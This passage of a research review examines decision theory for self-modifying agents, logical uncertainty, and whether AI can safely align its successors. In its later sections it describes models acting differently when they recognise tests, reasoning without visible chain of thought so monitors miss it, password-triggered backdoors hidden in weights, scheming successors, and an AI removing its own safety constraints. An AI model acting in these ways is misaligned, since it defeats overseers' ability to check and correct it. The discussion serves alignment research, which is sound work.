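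If the agent thinks its other self is 80% likely to press red, the expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green, so it presses red. If its other self has the same beliefs, it presses red too, so the agent's pessimism is self-fulfilling and it gets $5 instead of $10. Red has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to press it. The agent is logically uncertain because the 80% is a belief about what its own code outputs when given a different input.

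UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it compares the four possible policies and chooses the one that presses green in both rounds. An agent that uses UDT 1.0 therefore has a reason to change its design. If it could press green in the first round and force its second choice to be green, it would expect $10 instead of $4.

Any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like this. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The button example violates this assumption, because choosing green twice is the better policy but green looks worse than red in each round.

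Given policy coordination and fairness, the proof is short. The agent's actual policy has an equally good version without self-modification, so by assumption each action in that version looks at least as good as the one the agent takes. But Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The agent's self-trust follows from assuming that its decisions fit together, not from how it makes them.

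### What the agent has to believe about itself

In the main theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Suppose that today it can either act normally or rewire itself to take a particular action tomorrow. The rewiring can change its response to only one other observation and cannot force it to rewire itself again.

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as the sham version would be if the agent were going to take the forced action tomorrow anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
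2. That can't be more than the value of the best pair of actions, one for today and one for tomorrow, in which today's action involves no rewiring.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if tomorrow's self takes its part of the best pair, whatever that part turns out to be. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "faith in joint argmax", where argmax is the mathematician's name for the option with the highest value.
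4. The agent is certain that the best action for tomorrow's self to choose on its own is also its part of the best pair.
5. The agent is certain that tomorrow's self will choose by UDT 1.0. Leaving tomorrow's self alone is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring it.

In the button game, the argument fails at step 4. The best pair is green and green, but the agent thinks its other self will probably choose red.

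This theorem respects the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know how it will make future decisions, but not what they will be. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen the severe limits on rewiring, but not to remove them entirely, because an agent can't learn from experience whether it was wise to change itself permanently.

### Where the proof needs omniscience

Step 3 requires more self-knowledge than it seems to. Suppose the agent's prior makes tomorrow worth $60 if its later self takes action A and $50 if it takes action B. A limited agent may not know which figure is higher, because each is the result of a long calculation. If it gives A and B equal chances of having the higher figure, and sees no link between which one does and how good the actions are, it values "whichever has the higher figure" at $55. Forcing A is worth $60, so the agent expects to gain $5 by rewiring a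 later self that would have chosen A anyway.

A logically omniscient agent knows the result of every comparison, so the gap disappears for such an agent. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle after all.

Steps 4 and 5 also require the agent to be certain of the results of calculations it hasn't done. Throughout the proof, the agent has expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system could represent these without contradiction, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues say that a realistic theorem has to deal with logical uncertainty directly, and they propose to start from logical induction.

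A logical inductor's early beliefs make a poor prior, so Demski and colleagues hope an updateless agent could ignore a bad prior whenever there is nothing to gain by sticking to it. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown, every bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

Suppose 18 demonstration tosses all land heads, making the chance of heads on the next toss 19/20. If Omega rewards only agents that would have paid after seeing those 18 heads, paying has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so UDT 1.1 refuses. It would pay if the chance of heads were below 10/11. But if Omega's reward depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays despite the 18 heads, because it uses the evidence only when Omega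 does. The hope is that an agent could treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but nobody has yet worked out how.

It isn't even clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest the agent's entire state of belief, but a sentence that lists every price in a logical inductor is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences, which make each day's change of prices a Bayesian update on the new price list. But the rules are too weak, because they allow an inductor to assign probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, so that any change is an event to which it had assigned probability 0.

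A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, made the theory of self-modification somewhat more realistic. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the paper drops the special class of modifications that always work and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of an updateless agent might communicate. In the button game, a message would be enough, because a second self that knew the first had pressed green would be choosing between $10 and nothing.

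### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* directly addresses the gap in step 3. The draft is undated but was online by June 2026, on the website of a mathematics doctoral student who goes by Ed. It is very probably by Eduard Kapelko, the only author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which the site lists among Ed's projects.

Its first theorem allows step 3 to fail by an amount ε. The later steps don't magnify the error, so the agent's preference for rewiring is at most ε. In the example with actions A and B, ε is $5. If steps 4 and 5 also hold only approximately, their errors add to the total.

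The draft then has the agent face the same decisions repeatedly, and uses a theory of bounded learners that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. Such a learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its payoff. It has to keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff than the learner expects, until the hypothesis has a record of payoffs falling short of its predictions. Under the draft's assumptions, the agent's average error over all rounds tends to zero, and so does the average strength of its wish to rewire itself.

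The agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. If it makes a $5 error in round 1, round 10, round 100 and so on, then after a million rounds it has made seven errors, which average less than a hundredth of a cent per round. That would be fine for a trader, but an agent that can modify itself could make a permanent change in a single bad round, and the theorem gives no point after which bad rounds stop. Logical induction has the same weakness.

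The draft also assumes that the agent's choice at one moment is no evidence about its choice at another. This is an odd assumption about two runs of the same code, and much of updateless decision theory is about cases where it fails. The draft offers two ways to drop it. The first covers only situations in which the same action is best whatever the agent does at the other moment, which excludes the button game. In the second, the agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It can do this without permanently altering itself because, under the fairness assumption, a rewiring is worth the same as a sham rewiring combined with the action the real one would force, which the agent can safely try.

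An agent that explored like this would discover that pressing green twice pays $10, but only by keeping an estimate for every pair of actions and choosing both actions together, much as UDT 1.1 does. This method suits a game with two buttons better than it suits a successor whose options nobody can list. The successor must also share the agent's system of prices, and the draft does not cover what happens if the successor has its own beliefs.

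For now the draft is best read as a plan for a proof. It relies on extra conditions for logical inductors that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help, and they gave no algorithm for meeting them. An appendix meant to show that certain assumptions are weaker than others fails to do so, because its example violates one of the assumptions in question. Still, the draft makes a useful advance by showing that a small failure of self-knowledge gives an agent only a small reason to rewrite itself.

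### A check that the candidate can consult

All these theorems are about whether an agent would *prefer* to change itself, not whether anyone could reliably tell if a change is an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that accepts or rejects a proposed update. The gate could be a set of tests or another AI model, as long as it always finishes.

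They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. The current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the replacement, it has accepted a program no better than the old one, and if it rejects the replacement, it has turned down an improvement.

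Requiring the gate only to find *some* improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help, because the list can consist of copies of the current program and one candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. Allowing the gate to use coin tosses and be wrong up to a third of the time on each proposal doesn't help either. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could do the same job without randomness by working through every sequence of tosses, calculating the chance of acceptance and accepting whenever it was at least half. Hiding the gate's code makes a candidate that defeats it harder to build, but such a candidate still exists.

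The guarantees hold again if the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and counts anything unfinished as a failure. A candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running it, because the gate takes longer to run than the candidate's time limit allows. But the guarantees then apply only to the timed score, which Moser and colleagues show can rise while the true score falls.

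Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks but is too slow on every one, so its true score is 10 and its timed score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. The gate accepts the update because the timed score rises to 1, even though the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

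*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies a related problem in learning from data. Its agent changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. For example, it might fit more and more complicated curves because each matches the data at hand a little better. If nothing limits how complicated the curves can get, a good match eventually gives no evidence about how well a curve will fit new data. Wang and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees of learning hold exactly when there is a cap on the complexity of everything the agent could turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if it stays under such a cap and does better by a set margin on separate data.

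### What the impossibility leaves open

None of this contradicts the theorems about updateless agents. The impossibility rules out a method that is right about every possible update. By the same argument, no program can give every improvement a probability above one half and every other update a probability below it. But an agent that maximises expected utility only needs probabilities good enough for its gains to outweigh its mistakes. It will misjudge a replacement that consults the agent's verdict and does the opposite, but if it refuses anything that looks built to do this, the worst result of each refusal is a missed improvement.

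The slow program better shows why beliefs about unfinished computations matter. The gate scores it 0 because it counts unfinished answers as wrong. Someone who read the code would see that the program waits and then gives the right answer. If they gave each slow task a 99% chance of coming out right, they would expect the original program to solve 9.9 tasks and the update to solve about 8.9, so they would reject the update. Reliable probabilities of this kind would prevent the decline without a longer test, but real programs are seldom so easy to read.

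However, a proof that an agent trusts its later selves doesn't mean that anyone else should trust them. The theorems measure everything by the agent's own prior and utility function. An agent that cared only about the timed score could satisfy every assumption, keep its design forever and approve all five updates to the slow program.

Demski has since turned to trust between different reasoners. In *Coherent Care*, he says a real drawback of UDT is that somebody has to supply the prior, including which mathematical truths it contains. This drawback seems especially serious to him for trust between people and AI, whose concepts may differ. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a 2026 page from a research mentoring programme, he now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and works with agents that update in the ordinary way. He models the progress of human science and philosophy as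 one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

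## 2024–2026: Whether aligning trained systems depends on such a theory

In 2024 MIRI stopped employing the people working on the theory it had called for ten years earlier. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. That August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been unemployed for just over a month and had set up a page where readers could fund his research.

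By then MIRI was trying to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development. It had also started a team to work on the technical side of regulation, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*. One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wondered why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor the research the pause was supposed to make time for. MIRI's stated reason for not sponsoring it was timing, which doesn't imply that alignment can do without the theory.

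Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal agents, went further in a November 2025 essay, arguing that trained systems have removed the main reason for wanting a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Successors that nobody writes by hand

The argument about successors dates from when MIRI expected superintelligence to grow from a "seed", a program in something like an ordinary programming language that would work for well-understood reasons and improve mainly by rewriting itself. A seed would have to rely on computations that it had written but whose results it could not predict. Wyeth accepts that the argument applies to such a program.

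A leading AI model, by contrast, consists of up to trillions of numbers that nobody can read as a program, and it can't easily improve itself by editing them. If such a model became a capable engineer and wanted a better successor, it would probably train one, as its own developers did. It would then have to make sure that training gave the successor the right goals, which is the problem human developers already face. Logical uncertainty is therefore a bottleneck for the AI only if it is also one for people, and Wyeth thinks it isn't.

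He expects that if people can align the first AI engineer more intelligent than they are, it can align its successor by similar means. He doesn't conclude that people can leave alignment to AI, because somebody has to align the first one.

An AI working as an engineer might eventually learn enough to write a seed of the old kind. Wyeth doesn't think this possibility is much reason to study the Löbian obstacle now. In Wyeth's view, an aligned AI wouldn't rush into something so risky when it could train another successor by methods that had already worked, and if the AI were misaligned, people would be better off if it didn't know how to give a seed its own goals. The argument about an aligned AI assumes that it would be free to wait. Levine points out that competition drives people to delegate to technology they don't understand, because those who refuse get left behind. An AI working for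 one of several rival companies could face the same pressure.

### The neuroscientist's scanner

Wyeth's claim that logical uncertainty isn't a bottleneck for people rests on an analogy. A neuroscientist watches a live recording of someone's brain activity and tries to predict what that person will say next. The recording is so detailed that she can't run her best model on all of it in real time, so she runs a less demanding model on a few summary statistics and makes somewhat worse predictions. According to Wyeth, she knows about as much as she would if her scanner had recorded only those statistics. In either case, she is uncertain about what she could have learned from the rest of the data.

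He thinks engineers are in the same position with a neural network. Technically they are logically uncertain about it, but in practice they can treat this as ordinary scientific uncertainty and learn about the network by testing it, as a psychologist or neuroscientist would. They can run the network on any input they choose, and are uncertain only about which inputs it will receive.

Wyeth makes the same point about training. Nobody has time to read all the data used to train a large model, so people have ordinary empirical uncertainty about what the model will learn. If someone read it all but still couldn't work out what the training process would produce, their uncertainty would be logical instead, but they could hardly predict the model any better.

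For everyday use, the analogy works well. If a model makes no serious mistakes on a million inputs drawn at random from real use, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that its rate of serious mistakes on such inputs is below about three in a million. That still allows up to about 3,000 serious mistakes in a billion uses, but the figure is easy to understand, and it is clear how to improve it.

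The analogy is weaker for inputs that nobody can sample. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password, which its weights store in a scrambled form that no feasible search could reverse. A neuroscientist with a coarse scanner can ask for a better one, but the model's developers already have every weight, and no realistic number of tests will turn up the password. They can make progress only by reasoning about the weights, perhaps by finding the part that checks for a password without learning the password itself.

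Wyeth can accept this example because he doesn't say that testing is enough. He agrees that mathematical models of networks can help, but regards building them as normal applied mathematics that doesn't depend on resolving any philosophical confusion. Much of ARC's work on estimating rare behaviour from a network's weights fits that description, but ARC also had to ask what makes an estimate from incomplete arguments good, a question that neither statistics nor standard probability theory answered.

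If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, even a million clean tests don't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Psychologists face the same difficulty with subjects who know they are in a study, so it isn't specific to logical uncertainty. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity have an advantage over psychologists. To act differently in tests, the model has to work out whether it is in one, and the researchers could in principle find that computation.

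In practice, the most useful summary of a model's thinking is often its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Levine notes that safety practice relies heavily on monitoring this text, while newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. Tests can also be easy to recognise. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI doing research that saves a test for hidden motives as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read it. They also note that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might identify a test from clues that no human reviewer would think to check.

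Wyeth makes a good case that engineers can lack knowledge about something without being philosophically puzzled by it. He has shown much less about whether ordinary scientific methods can supply that knowledge. Those methods haven't yet been enough to deal with hidden passwords or models that recognise tests.

### As hard as complexity theory?

Wyeth's other reason for avoiding a general theory of logical uncertainty is that he thinks it is completely intractable. He guesses that it would be about as hard as the major problems of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

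A theory that gave the right probability for every problem and every time limit would have to settle whether certain ciphers can be broken quickly. Suppose a program stretches a short secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits. Someone who has seen enough of the stream could in principle work out the next bit by trying every key. With only an hour to think, they should presumably give each value of that bit a probability of 50%, unless there is some fast way to break the cipher. Proving that no such method exists would also prove that P is not equal to NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory.

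Logical induction avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to identify which fast methods exist. It guarantees only that the market's prices will eventually do as well as any fast method that does exist. This is a large part of why its guarantees don't specify how long that will take. Wyeth would rather work only on the parts of the problem that safety requires. His comparison is less discouraging now than it was in 2025, since AI has begun to settle major questions in theoretical computer science. But apart from the difficulty, he also doubts that a clean general theory exists.

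In his February 2026 post *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth compares agency to life, which has many underlying principles, such as evolution, but also a great variety of mechanisms. Readers challenged him. One replied that flaws in a theory usually mean a better one can be found, and that a good theory of bounded agents should turn into the existing theory of unbounded agents as the bound grows. Wyeth answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like if one existed, but gives no reason to think one does.

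Another reader objected on more practical grounds that safety can't be based on anything a mind would later edit out of itself, and that knowing what will survive requires understanding minds in general. Wyeth thought it was a strategic mistake to aim at the nature of minds when the goal is to understand trust. The reader's objection matters even if successors come from training, since a model that trains its successor also determines which of its own traits are passed on.

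### Two uses that remain, and Demski's case for trust

Wyeth allows that a theory of logical uncertainty might help alignment in two other ways. One is to define what an AI should do for a person who hasn't had time to think everything through. Suppose someone asks an assistant to draft a pension plan that they would reject after a month of study. Ideally the AI would serve the view they would have reached, but that view is the result of a computation that nobody has run. Using it as a target would require a way to distinguish the same person thinking for longer from somebody else talking them into a different view.

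The other use is to work out which kinds of computation people can safely delegate, and so which kinds of AI they can safely build. Wyeth has more sympathy for both ideas than for the argument about successors, but he isn't sure that either is the bottleneck. He thinks it will be harder to make an AI pursue any specific goal than to decide what the goal should be.

Demski defends the study of tiling on broader grounds. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and have to deny it that chance. So even builders who never intend to let an AI modify itself need to know whether it would keep its constraints. He also treats people's trust in an AI as a case of the same question.

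Demski also concedes that he can imagine researchers completely solving the part of the problem that concerns logical uncertainty without learning much about trust between people and AI. He suspects that this part mainly helps an AI trust another AI when both have exactly specified values. Wyeth finds Demski's general approach plausible and frames two problems he considers important in terms of trust. People would have better grounds to trust an AI if they could read what it knows, and an AI that lets people correct it is in a sense trusting them.

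However, a discussion under one of Demski's proposals contains an argument against Wyeth's view. A reader suggested that researchers could set aside full self-improvement by assuming that an AI's basic learning method stays fixed while its abilities grow. The response was that if nobody knows what algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. Wyeth's picture, in which one model openly trains the next, assumes that no such agent has formed.

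### Models that help to build their successors

AI models already do part of the work that Wyeth describes. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on new models by August 2026, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

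The closest thing to a direct test of Wyeth's prediction is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept what improved the scores on public tests. Human researchers had suggested methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

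In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained roughly 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on a set of simulated ethical tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

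Sonnet used the kind of methods people use, as Wyeth predicted, and neither the agents nor the researchers needed a theory of logical uncertainty. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet was also working to raise its score on the same kind of test that produced the final figure, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

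Chen and colleagues warn that their agents can't work on a fault that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. They propose, among other remedies, estimating very improbable risks accurately enough for the agents to reduce them, which is close to what ARC is trying to do.

Good scores may not carry over to larger models either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's results and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

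Anthropic says it is especially unsure how alignment would go if models built their successors entirely on their own. The models might discover solutions that people have missed, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound with each generation, "growing more frequent but less understood". Even if each generation has a 99% chance of aligning the next, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is only 82%. The odds might improve as the models get better at alignment research, or get worse as successors become harder to check.

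### What people can hand over

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein said that people can't safely delegate a problem they don't yet understand, and counted logical uncertainty among such problems. Many researchers now hope to delegate alignment itself to AI. Joe Carlsmith considers this an especially important use of AI and, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, examines how it could fail. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith said that whether it can be done safely is basically "the key question" for solving alignment.

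Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a version of the plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

Their main worry is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model says about a large one. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make errors that no human would make, or give arguments that no human can follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an error might not be discovered until a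 dangerous system has been released.

Even correct research could lead to the wrong conclusion if its results are treated as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next model is not scheming as if it is. Starting from even odds, ten independent results reduce the probability of scheming to about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence either way if it is. Taking that chance into account, the probability of scheming is about 5%, or 50 times higher.

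This is partly a problem of logical uncertainty. A reader with enough time could often work out from the papers which assumptions they share, but an overseer with thousands of papers has to decide what to treat as independent before anyone has checked. ARC's estimators require much the same decision about the parts of a network. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents combine related evidence, and borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, rather than asking for a general theory.

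The results on automated research fit the 2014 warning fairly well. Agents did best where people had already defined success, as they had for the ten faults. A theorem is even easier to delegate, because a proof checker can confirm the answer. Logical induction has made part of the theory easier to delegate, because researchers can now ask an AI to prove or refute precise conjectures about logical inductors. Finding the right definition of trust is harder to delegate. Demski has said that some of his goals are now mathematical problems, but that new theorems about tiling also need new ideas, which take philosophical skill.

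A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* put the pessimistic case in terms of logical uncertainty. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capability by objective results such as revenue, but they have to rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. The reader concluded that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research simply as a mathematical fact. Nobody yet knows whether this is true, but if it is, no amount of effort will change it.

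### What would change the argument

To make his case, Wyeth would need evidence from harder tests than the one with Sonnet and Opus. Successful alignment across a larger gap in ability and over several generations would be much stronger evidence, as would success on faults that the agents' developers hadn't described in advance. One team could train a hidden fault into a model, and another could try to find and remove it using only AI researchers and the usual methods. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research itself, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to catch them. If the usual methods kept working when the model could tell it was being tested, the argument that trained systems need a special theory would be very weak.

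Supporters of developing the theory would need to name a decision that developers would make differently if they had it. Dewey asked much the same of MIRI in 2017. A theorem about when a weaker reasoner should trust a stronger one could meet this demand if developers could check its assumptions on a trained network and if it applied by a known date. The theory's supporters would also have to show that narrower tools, such as ARC's estimators or better statistics for related evidence, can't do the same job.

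Researchers would also need to finish the theory in time. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted in 2024 that this was possible, but that was before AI systems could prove famous conjectures in days. Researchers might now finish the theory much sooner than Soares and Yudkowsky expected, if someone can state precisely what needs to be proved.
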